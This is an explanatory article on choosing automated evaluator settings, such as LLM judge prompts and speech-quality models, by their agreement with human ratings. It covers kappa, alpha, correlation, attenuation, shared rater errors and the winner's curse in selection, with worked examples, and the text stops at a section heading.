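# Choosing automated evaluator settings by their agreement with human judgements

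## What is being chosen, and how agreement is measured

An automated grader is any procedure that gives an item a score or verdict without a person examining it. The item may be a recording, a compressed video, a translation or a chatbot's answer, and the grader may be a sound-level meter, a formula for picture quality or a language model. Every grader has settings, and the right values can rarely be derived from theory. The usual method is to try several settings on items that people have already rated and keep the one whose output agrees best with those ratings.

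Suppose a company wants a language model, called a *judge* in this role, to mark its chatbot's answers PASS or FAIL. The engineers are choosing between two prompts. The brief prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the strict prompt tells the judge to look for errors and fail any answer that contains one. Three support specialists have already marked 40 answers. The judge's verdicts match theirs on 37 of the 40 with the brief prompt and on 36 with the strict prompt. The simplest rule is to choose the prompt with the most matches, which here is the brief one.

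The prompt is only one of a judge's settings. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes judges that look at a single answer, a pair or a longer list, and return a score, a ranking or a pick of the best. The user can add a rubric (written marking criteria) or examples of human marking, combine several models' verdicts, and run each pair twice with the order swapped, because judges' preferences shift with position. The model and the threshold score below which an answer fails are also settings. Other kinds of evaluator have settings too, such as a loudness meter's time constant, which fixes how long a stretch of sound the meter averages over. A *configuration* is one complete combination of settings. Four models, five prompts and three thresholds already make 60 configurations.

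### The selection procedure

1. Several people rate the same sample of items, independently and under written instructions.
2. The experimenter pools the ratings, so that each item has one value, the *pooled label*: a majority vote for verdicts, a mean or median for scores.
3. Each candidate configuration grades the same items.
4. The experimenter computes how well each configuration's output agrees with the pooled labels.
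5. The configuration with the highest agreement wins.
6. The winner then grades a *held-out set*, rated items that played no part in the search.

*Build an expert judge*, Chrome for Developers' guide for web developers, describes a procedure in which three experts each mark 30 to 50 samples PASS or FAIL and write down their reasons. If the experts agree too little, they rewrite the rubric and start again. The developer then compares the judge with the majority vote, reads the judge's reasoning where the two differ, and revises the prompt until agreement reaches a target. The final test uses 15 to 20 fresh samples. With so few samples, a single item changes the agreement percentage by five points or more, so the test will detect little besides gross failures.

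Automated evaluators are tuned to agree with human judgements mainly because collecting those judgements is expensive. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes human graders as the gold standard for quality but expensive and slow, and recommends using them to calibrate model-based graders. Some items need no human rating, such as a program that can be checked by running its tests. But how loud a sound seems, or how badly compression spoils a picture, is a fact about people's reactions and can't be measured independently of them. When people rate the correctness of a medical answer, their ratings stand in for a standard that exists separately but may be expensive to consult, and the raters can be wrong.

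Sound and video engineers have long had a standard human reference, the *mean opinion score* (MOS). A panel listens to or watches each sample under fixed conditions, and each member picks one of five categories from "bad" (1) to "excellent" (5). For N ratings R₁ to R_N of one sample,

MOS = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

The mean opinion score (MOS) began in telephone engineering, where listeners in a quiet room scored calls. The International Telecommunication Union now publishes standard procedures for speech and video, and a video panel normally has at least 15 viewers. Averaging treats the five rating categories as evenly spaced, although people do not perceive them that way. The same clip can also get a different MOS depending on which other clips are shown, because participants tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale whatever the range of quality. Small differences in MOS mean little,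 since the scores of two digital photographs must differ by about 0.46 before three-quarters of viewers can tell which is better.

### Agreement between verdicts

*Percent agreement*, Pₒ, is the number of items on which the grader and people give the same verdict, divided by the total number of items. In the example, it is 92.5% for the brief prompt and 90% for the strict one. Percent agreement can be high even when the grader does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. If nine answers in ten deserve a PASS, a grader that always returns PASS scores 90%.

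*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the free part:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement to expect if each side kept its own proportions of PASS and FAIL but handed the verdicts out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it. Now suppose that the specialists failed only four of the 40 answers, and that the brief prompt gave these results:

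| | Specialists: PASS | Specialists: FAIL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: PASS | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Judge: FAIL | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The judge passes 39 of the 40 answers and the specialists pass 36, so the probability that they agree on PASS by chance is 0.975 × 0.90 = 0.8775. The probability for FAIL is 0.025 × 0.10 = 0.0025. Pₑ is therefore 0.88, and κ = (0.925 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) = 0.38. The judge agrees with the specialists on 92.5% of the answers but misses three of the four bad ones. If the strict prompt caught all four but wrongly failed four good answers, its Pₑ would be 0.74 and its κ would be 0.62, well above the judge's 0.38.

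The gap between percent agreement and kappa widens when one verdict is rare. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 "yes" items out of 100, split on the other ten (five each way), and never agree on a "no". Percent agreement is 90%, but kappa is −0.05. Another of its tables, in which the two verdicts are about equally common, has 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.70. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect in real data. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes". When the paper rebalanced the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

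When nearly all items get the same label, a low kappa is better read as a warning that the sample has too few rare cases to test the grader on them, though many researchers treat it as a defect of kappa. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), the annotators judged nearly every item correct, and kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one of them never varied. The paper therefore also reports percent agreement and Gwet's AC1, which uses a different formula for chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) includes raw percentages in its study of safety grading for similar reasons. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another replacement, the B-statistic. But in their table where the two raters never both said "no", B is about 0.90 and AC1 is 0.89. If one of those raters had been a safety judge and the other the human reference, the judge would have missed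 every bad item. Reporting all four counts in the table helps more than changing the coefficient.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For verdicts, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch; for scores, it is usually the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers agree on six items out of ten and alpha is only 0.095. Cohen's kappa for the same ratings is 0.091. The two differ slightly because alpha estimates chance agreement from all raters' verdicts pooled together, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own proportions. In the chatbot example, alpha is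 0.37 for the brief prompt and 0.61 for the strict one.

One widely used scale calls a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that the thresholds are not universally accepted. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in AI responses, is typical of current reports. Its judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71), and pairs of humans agreed on 88.9% (κ = 0.76).

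Chance correction does not settle which configuration to keep, because that also depends on which mistakes matter. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of them violations of a policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Percent agreement favours B, 89.5% to 84.7%, and kappa worked out from the same counts also favours B, 0.42 to 0.38. Yet Collot and colleagues would choose A. Their purpose is to compare how often different models commit violations. If a judge flags a share TPR of true violations and a share FPR of acceptable responses, then a true difference Δx between two models' violation rates shows up as

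Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so A preserves more of the real difference. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable responses passed. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The argument assumes that the labels are correct, but pooled human verdicts may not be.

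### Agreement between scores

When grader and people give numbers, the usual measure is *Pearson correlation*. For grader scores xᵢ and pooled human scores yᵢ, with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. *Spearman correlation*, ρ, is the same calculation on ranks. If no two items tie, it reduces to

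ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks and n the number of items. Spearman correlation ignores the spacing of the scores, so a grader that squeezes all good items between 4 and 5 loses nothing as long as it orders them correctly.

Both r and ρ ignore a constant offset. Suppose people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The deviations from the means are identical, so r and ρ are both 1, although the judge scores every answer one point lower than people do. Alpha with squared distances is 0.71 because it counts the offset. The offset doesn't change how the answers rank, but it matters a good deal if every answer scored below 3 goes back for rewriting.

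Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Judge's Verdict* around this weakness. They had 54 language models mark 1,994 answers that three experts had also marked. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average, but only 27 of those also reached a kappa within or above the range typical between two experts.

### Items and systems

All the measures so far can describe *item-level agreement*, which is how closely the grader and people match on individual items. Often the user wants to know which of several systems is better. *System-level correlation* measures how well the grader's ranking of the systems matches people's. To calculate it, the user averages each system's results over many items, ranks the systems once by the grader and once by the people, and correlates the two rankings. Averaging cancels errors that fall evenly on all systems,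 but not errors that favour one of them.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured item-level and system-level agreement on the same data. Five judges re-marked 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Item-level agreement with the votes was low throughout, with a median kappa of 0.22. Han and Kim compared the rankings of nine systems using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The judge Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 but a tau of 0.89, meaning it put two of the 36 pairs in the opposite order to the voters. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, reversed 15. Luna also favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did, a bias that averaging does not remove.

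The low kappas partly reflect how the study measured agreement. Each comparison had only one user's vote, which is a noisy reference. The study also excluded comparisons that users had called a tie, but the judges returned ties on 12% to 22% of items, and each of these counted as a disagreement.

Averaging ratings does not produce good agreement on every quality. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between judge and human ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging by model improved agreement substantially overall, but agreement on deference stayed poor. The choice of test items also matters. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that item-level tests made of natural answers predicted judges' relative performance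 at ranking systems better than tests made of adversarial answers. Someone building a leaderboard should therefore select evaluator settings by system-level correlation, and someone filtering individual answers should select them by item-level agreement.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that would recur if people rated the same items again. *Validity* is how well a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Artstein (2017) states in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that agreement among independent raters shows that the process is reliable, and that a reliable process is necessary but not sufficient for correct labels.

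Even high agreement between annotators does not guarantee that their annotations are reliable. Artstein describes a search for mentions of gene renaming, which make up about 200 of 19,000 words. Two annotators who each marked 200 entirely different words would still agree on 98% of the text. Correcting for chance agreement reveals this problem but can miss others. When annotators rated the coherence of a virtual character's replies from 1 to 5, alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.86 overall for one pair, but 0.94 for on-topic replies and 0.14 for off-topic ones. The overall figure concealed that the pair could tell the two kinds of reply apart but could hardly rank the off-topic ones. Unreliable human ratings also limit the agreement that even a perfect grader can reach, and the next section derives this limit.

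Validity is harder to check because no agreement coefficient measures it. Raters who unknowingly preferred longer answers, correct or not, would agree with one another and give much the same ratings a month later. The configuration that best reproduced this preference would then score highest, both in the search and on the held-out set.

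## Theory: how errors by human raters limit agreement

A person who rates the same answer on two different days may give it a 3 and then a 4. Averaging many ratings tends to cancel random errors like this. Other errors recur, such as those caused by all the raters preferring longer answers. A mistake that the automated grader and the raters both make on the same items is a *shared error*. Shared errors raise the agreement between the grader and people, while random errors lower it by an amount that can be worked out in advance.

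### Attenuation

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random error in two sets of measurements pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Statisticians call this effect *attenuation*. To derive it, write the grader's score for an item as x = t + e and the pooled human rating as y = u + f. Here t and u are the parts that would recur if the grader and the people did the job again, while e and f are random errors that average zero. Suppose that the errors have no correlation with each other or with t and u. They then drop out of the covariance but still add to the variances:

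Cov(x, y) = Cov(t, u)

Var(x) = Var(t) + Var(e)

Var(y) = Var(u) + Var(f)

Reliability is the share of the variance that recurs, so rel(x) = Var(t)/Var(x) and rel(y) = Var(u)/Var(y). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives

r_observed = r_true × √[rel(x) × rel(y)]

where r_true is the correlation between t and u. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, illustrate the size of the effect with a true correlation of 0.8 and an error variance three-quarters as large as the true variance on each side. Each reliability is then 1/1.75 = 0.57, and the observed correlation falls to about 0.46.

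Rating more items does not reduce the shortfall in agreement, because each new item is rated with as much error as the old ones. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes this point directly after its own derivation. Collecting more ratings of the same items does reduce the shortfall.

A perfect grader has r_true = 1 and no random error, so its correlation with the pooled label is √rel(y). This is the *ceiling*, the highest expected correlation between any grader and that set of ratings if the grader's errors are independent of the errors in the ratings.

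### Averaging several raters

If k people rate each item and err independently, the error variance of their mean is 1/k of one person's. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

relₖ = k × rel₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × rel₁]

Here rel₁ is the reliability of a single rater and relₖ that of the mean of k raters. Suppose that rel₁ is 0.5. This is a realistic figure: in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the reliability of individual human ratings ran from 0.49 to 0.55. The correlations to expect are:

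| Raters in the pool | Reliability of their mean | Perfect grader against the mean | One further rater against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

With five raters of this quality, the ceiling is above 0.9. Noisier ratings require far more raters to reach the same level. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which predicts how safe a street looks to pedestrians, estimates the reliability of a single rating at 0.138. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a ceiling of 0.9 would then take about 27 ratings per image.

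The ceiling depends on the items as well as the raters. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive it from the raw votes in a listening or viewing test:

ceiling = √{[Var(y) − v/n] / Var(y)}

Var(y) is the variance of the mean scores across recordings, v is the average variance among votes for the same recording, and n is the number of votes per recording. Two of the speech tests analysed had between five and six votes per recording. In one, the recordings' mean scores varied little (Var(y) = 0.60) and listeners disagreed substantially (v = 0.83), so the formula gives a ceiling of 0.87. In the other, the mean scores varied more (Var(y) = 1.51) and listeners disagreed less (v = 0.48), so the ceiling is 0.97. Across all 18 tests with the necessary data, the ceilings range from 0.86 to 0.99. A grader whose scores correlate at 0.85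 with human scores is therefore close to the ceiling in one test but well below it in another.

### Agreeing with people better than they agree with each other

As the table above shows, two raters with a reliability of 0.5 correlate with each other at 0.5, because both make random errors. A perfect grader correlates at 0.71 with either of them, because only one side of the comparison is noisy, and at 0.91 with the mean of five such raters. Reports on language-model judges often say that the judge agrees with people more closely than people agree with one another, which is less impressive than it sounds for this reason.

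An imperfect grader can look better than human raters. A sixth rater, no better than the other five, would have a correlation of 0.65 with their mean, well above the 0.5 between two individual raters. A grader that had a correlation of 0.5 with the mean of five would match the human-to-human figure, but its correlation with the error-free rating would be only 0.5/0.91 = 0.55, compared with 0.71 for a single human rater.

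*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a judge's correlation with the mean of 16 experts to the correlation between single experts. This comparison is unequal because averaging removes most of the experts' noise. If two experts correlated at 0.5, a seventeenth would reach 0.69 against the mean of the others for that reason alone. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the effect of pooling from the quality of the judge. Four people labelled 168 images, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.53. The judge reached 0.73 against their majority label but only 0.53 to 0.58 against each person separately, so most of its apparent lead over the humans came from pooling their labels.

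A grader can still beat a single rater in a fair comparison. If its correlation with the error-free rating were 0.75, it would predict the group's average better than one person (0.71) but worse than the mean of two people (0.82). The grader could gain this small advantage without unusual insight into quality, just by applying one standard throughout, because individual raters have off days and personal tastes.

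The human limit can therefore be either the ceiling or the correlation of one rater with the pooled label of the rest. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates both and treats only the second as human-level performance. The two can differ widely. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of people speaking a second language. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average and one rater correlated at 0.62 with the panel's mean, but the ceiling was 0.99.

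### PASS and FAIL verdicts

The same reasoning works for verdicts, with simpler arithmetic. Suppose that the pooled label is wrong on 20% of items, at random, whatever the item and whatever the grader says about it. A perfect grader then agrees with the label on 80% of items. A grader that is right on a share a of the items can match the label in two ways, by being right when the label is right or wrong when the label is wrong:

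agreement = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

If human raters mislabel 20% of items in a two-category task, a grader with 90% accuracy is expected to agree with them on 74% of items, and one with 80% accuracy on 68%. The ten-point gap in accuracy becomes a six-point gap in agreement, but the better grader still scores higher. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove this for c categories and an error rate η, with errors spread evenly over the wrong categories. The difference in accuracy between any two graders is multiplied by 1 − cη/(c − 1), which is 0.6 for two categories at 20% error and 0.75 for five. The graders' order stays the same as long as this factor is positive.

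Rater errors reduce the selector's statistical power. A difference 0.6 times as large needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many items to stand out as clearly from sampling error. Using more raters also helps. If five people each err independently on 20% of items, their majority vote is wrong on 6%, and the factor rises from 0.6 to 0.88.

However, Toner and Storkey also prove that no other pattern of label error preserves the order for every possible set of graders and items. Unequal error rates on good and bad answers can change it. For example, lenient raters might pass all 50 good answers in a set of 100 and 20 of the 50 bad ones, so their labels are again wrong on 20% of items. Grader A is right on 90% of both the good and the bad answers. Grader B passes every good answer but catches only 60% of the bad ones, so its accuracy is 80%. If the graders' errors on bad answers are independent of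 the raters', A is expected to agree with the labels on 74 answers and B on 76. B ranks higher despite being less accurate because it is lenient in the same way as the raters.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that this distortion can be undone if the raters' error rates are known. In the example, A and the raters both fail 27 answers, all of them bad. Since the raters catch 60% of bad answers, A must have failed 27/0.6 = 45 bad answers. A failed 50 answers in total, so the other five were good. By the same reasoning, the raters' 30 FAIL labels imply 50 bad answers, so A's true false-alarm rate is 5 in 50, or 10%. Treating the raters' labels as correct would give 33%, because A failed 23 of the 70 answers they passed. The method depends on good estimates of the raters' error rates, which usually have to come from a more trustworthy set of labels. It also requires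 that, among answers of the same true quality, the grader is no more likely to make a mistake when a rater does.

It is harder to say how much damage uneven errors do in practice. Toner and Storkey found severe damage when they fitted decision trees (classifiers built from chains of simple tests) to data with 42% of labels switched between paired categories. The tree that looked best on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. But when they used noisy labels to decide when to stop training neural networks, the outcome matched selection on clean labels, within the margin of error, in 93% of 60 combinations of dataset and training method. They had not expected this and say that their theory doesn't explain it. The result is encouraging for selection on imperfect labels, though the candidates were successive stages of one network and the label errors were artificial.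 Two judge prompts may differ in ways that cause more trouble, such as how much each rewards length.

### Shared errors

A grader that shares some of the raters' mistakes can agree with them more often than a perfect grader does. For example, the raters' pooled label might be wrong on 20 of 100 items, and a grader might be wrong on 10 of those 20 and no others. If there are only two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts on the same item match. The grader therefore agrees with the label on the 80 items where both are right and the 10 where both are wrong, which gives it 90% agreement. A perfect grader agrees only on the 80 items that the raters labelled correctly, so anyone selecting by agreement would choose the flawed grader over it.

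If g is the share of items that the grader gets wrong, h the share that the raters get wrong and b the share that both get wrong, then

agreement = 1 − g − h + 2b

For a perfect grader, g and b are zero, so agreement is 1 − h. An imperfect grader has higher agreement than this whenever b is larger than g/2, meaning that more than half of its mistakes are also the raters' mistakes. This condition does not depend on the grader's overall accuracy. A grader that made the same 20 errors as the raters and no others would score 100%.

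Adding items or raters does not fix errors that the raters share. Adding items only makes the wrong choice more certain. Adding raters does not help either, because if all five raters misjudge the same 20 items out of 100, their majority vote is still wrong on 20% of items, compared with 6% if their errors were independent.

The same is true of scores. Suppose that ratings reflect quality plus a common taste for long answers, that length is unrelated to quality, and that the taste adds a quarter as much variance as quality. With enough raters, the reliability of the mean rating approaches 1, and so does the apparent ceiling. But a grader that measured quality perfectly would correlate with the mean rating at only √(1/1.25) = 0.89, while one that also favoured length to the same degree as the raters could reach 1. In the derivation of attenuation, the taste for length belongs to u, the recurring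 part of the rating, not to the random error f. Saccenti and colleagues show more generally that errors common to both measurements can raise or lower a correlation, whereas independent errors only lower it.

Whether a bias that raters share counts as error depends on what the ratings are for. Pieper and Voran assume that the mean of many votes converges on an item's true quality, which they call very defensible. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) similarly defines the perfect predictor as one that returns the average rating people would give. Both choices suit ratings of perceived quality, but applying them to the correctness of a medical answer assumes that raters share no misconceptions.

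Errors can coincide because some items are hard. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested judges on three sets of textual inference problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 problems in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, far fewer than one such problem would be expected. The study notes that varying difficulty could explain the clustering, and the human label may be wrong on some of those problems.

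Difficulty alone, however, cannot give an imperfect grader higher expected agreement with raters than a perfect one. If raters are more likely to be right than wrong on every item, and the grader's verdict is otherwise independent of theirs, the correct verdict is always the most likely to match theirs. Toner and Storkey also prove a version of this. A perfect grader has lower expected agreement than a rival only if, on some items, most raters would be wrong and the rival is wrong too. Such items plausibly include fluent but false answers and answers with errors outside the raters' expertise.

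Re-marking disputed items is one way to check whether label errors distort a comparison between judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person who could not see the benchmark's labels re-marked items that either of two judges had apparently got wrong. The new marks favoured GPT-6 over the other judge, JEV, by 1.7 percentage points more than the original labels did in one comparison and 3.3 points more in another, so the label errors had evidently not cancelled out. This does not prove that JEV shared the labels' errors, since random errors also narrow the gap between two judges, but either explanation matters when choosing between configurations a point or two apart.

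### Dividing by the ceiling

Spearman also proposed running the attenuation formula backwards to estimate what the correlation would have been without random error:

r_corrected = r_observed / √[rel(x) × rel(y)]

When researchers compare an automated grader with human raters, they often correct the correlation only for the human raters' errors, by dividing it by the ceiling. This correction doesn't help in choosing among configurations that have all graded the same items, because it divides every configuration's correlation by the same number and so cannot change their order. It matters for judging how good the best configuration is, or for comparing results from panels of different reliability.

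Cumlin's speech example shows how the correction helps separate rater error from model error. DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts the quality of speech recordings, correlated at 0.87 with the mean of five ratings, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, its correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling fell to 0.70, so noisier ratings explain part of the drop. But dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 and 0.56, so the model itself must also be doing worse on those recordings. Cumlin checked the method by splitting real panels in half and measuring the correlation between the halves, which should equal the square of the ceiling if the halves are similar. The predicted correlation was 0.798 and the observed one 0.801 in a set of nearly 5,000 speech clips, and the figures were 0.26 and 0.30 in another speech dataset. However, both halves of a panel come from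 the same pool of people, so the check cannot detect a bias that they all share.

Defenders of the correction regard the uncorrected figure as the misleading one. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, estimates reliabilities from repeated measurements and concludes that mRNA levels largely determine protein levels once noise is accounted for. *Cross-comparison of MRCGP & MRCP(UK) in a database linkage study*, which compares two British medical examinations, argues that corrected correlations estimate more accurately how much two tests have in common. The two written tests in that study have high reliabilities, 0.89 and 0.91, so the correction raises their correlation by only 11%, and a modest error in either reliability would hardly change the result.

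Critics object mainly to large corrections that rest on doubtful estimates of reliability. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes how researchers who combined many studies of workers used a reliability of 0.60 for job performance, taken from the minority of studies that reported one. Many industrial psychologists were sceptical of the figure. Dividing by √0.60 raises every correlation by 29%, but the right increase would be 12% if the true reliability were 0.80.

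If the estimate of reliability is too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Suppose a grader correlates at 0.85 with a panel whose reliability is really 0.90. The corrected value is 0.90, but if a small or unrepresentative sample puts the reliability at 0.70, it becomes 1.02. Sampling error in the correlation can also push the corrected value above 1. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated psychological tests with a realistic, very high level of noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and one in ten was above 1. Their tests were far less reliable than a good rating panel, and both of the measures being correlated were noisy, so the result applies mainly to small panels or panels whose raters often disagree.

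Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting corrected values above 1 as 1.0, and *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also caps them at 1.0. This practice hides a useful warning. In the shared-error example, the grader agreed with the raters on 90% of items. Correcting that agreement for random rater error of 20% gives an accuracy of (0.90 − 0.20)/0.60, or 117%, which is impossible and shows that the grader's errors were not independent of the raters'. Capping the result at 100% would make a grader that is wrong on one item in ten appear perfect.

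Reliability can also be overestimated, which makes the correction too small. When raters see one another's scores, they may converge without becoming more accurate. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, the alpha among three experts rose from 0.41 in the first round of rating to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's first-round scores. Seeing these scores may have led the experts to correct real mistakes, adopt one person's opinion, or both.

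Schumacker repeats several cautions from Muchinsky (1996), including that a corrected correlation isn't comparable with an uncorrected one. In line with this, the speaking-test study warns against treating its grader's corrected correlation with the panel, 0.83, as a human target, since a single rater's figure is about 0.62. Muchinsky also held that the correction can show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two measures are unrelated. This is true of random error, but the correction doesn't show which measure the error comes from.

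Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 SummEval summaries with ratings from the three experts and five crowdworkers. For coherence, the judge's scores correlated at 0.57 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 with the crowdworkers'. The reliabilities of the two panels' mean ratings were 0.79 and 0.83, so the ceilings on correlation were 0.89 and 0.91, and correcting for rater error changes the correlations only to 0.64 and 0.03. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, but their ratings depended partly on which news article was summarised and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. The system accounted for about 1% of the variance in their mean ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The crowdworkers' ratings would therefore have been almost useless for choosing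 a judge to compare summarisation systems, however many people had taken part.

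## Theory: picking the best of many settings from a small sample

A search over settings can mislead even with perfect human labels, because the rated items are only a sample. A configuration's measured agreement depends on its true agreement, which is what it would score on an unlimited supply of similar items, and on which items happen to be in the sample. Choosing the highest score favours configurations that were lucky in the sample, so on average the winner's score is higher than its true agreement. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

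### How large the overstatement is

Suppose someone tests 100 configurations on 200 rated items, and each configuration truly agrees with people on 70% of items. The standard error of each measured agreement is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the configurations' errors are independent, the winner will score about 78%, although it is no better than the other 99.

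In practice the errors are correlated, since two prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same items. If the sample happens to contain many hard items, all the scores fall together. This shared part of the error doesn't affect which configuration wins, and over repeated samples it averages zero. Only the part that is separate for each configuration inflates the winner's score. If half of the error variance is shared, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √0.5:

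| Configurations tested | Winner's expected score, independent errors | Winner's expected score, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| 16 | 75.7% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 75.7% |
| 1,000 | 80.5% | 77.4% |

These figures assume that all the configurations are equally good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers real differences:

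expected overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the separate errors, s is the standard deviation of the configurations' true agreement, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per configuration (1.03 for four configurations, 2.5 for 100). If s is 3 points in the example and the errors are independent, the winner's score averages 81% and its true agreement averages 75%. The winner is then five points better than the typical configuration, but it appears eleven points better.

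Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of tasks. The scores measured accuracy on tasks with known answers, but the selection step is the same as in a search for judge settings. Between 44% and 60% of the error variance in the rewrites' measured gains was separate, close to the half assumed in the table. When the system reused the same 16 tasks in every round, the final instruction's score on them exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

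A held-out set removes this bias because the luck that helped a configuration win does not affect its score on new items. That score can still be too high or too low. When Hu and Tang re-scored instructions on 64 unused tasks, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The bias returns if the user compares several finalists on the held-out set and reports the best score, or keeps revising the prompt after looking at the held-out result.

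Holding items out leaves fewer for the search. One compromise is to split the items many times, choose on one part and score on the other, and average the results. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a version called SIREN, which gives better-scoring candidates more weight instead of picking a single winner. They tested it on prompts for 11 models answering mathematics and law questions. The winner's own score was 1 to 3 points above the reference value on average. Using that score led to the right conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN. The reference used SIREN's own weighting rule, which favours SIREN, but the winner's score would be too high under any rule.

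Testing a setting on held-out data does not make up for choosing it by the wrong criterion. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes an experiment with 32 judge configurations and 515 tasks, in which the judges were meant to estimate the share of outputs workers would accept. In each of 1,000 random splits, researchers chose a configuration on half the tasks and tested it on the other half. When they chose the configuration that ordered pairs of outputs best, the estimated share was off by an average of 10.5 points. Choosing the configuration with the smallest error in the share roughly halved that error and lowered accuracy on pairs by only 1.8 points.

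### Comparing two graders on the same items

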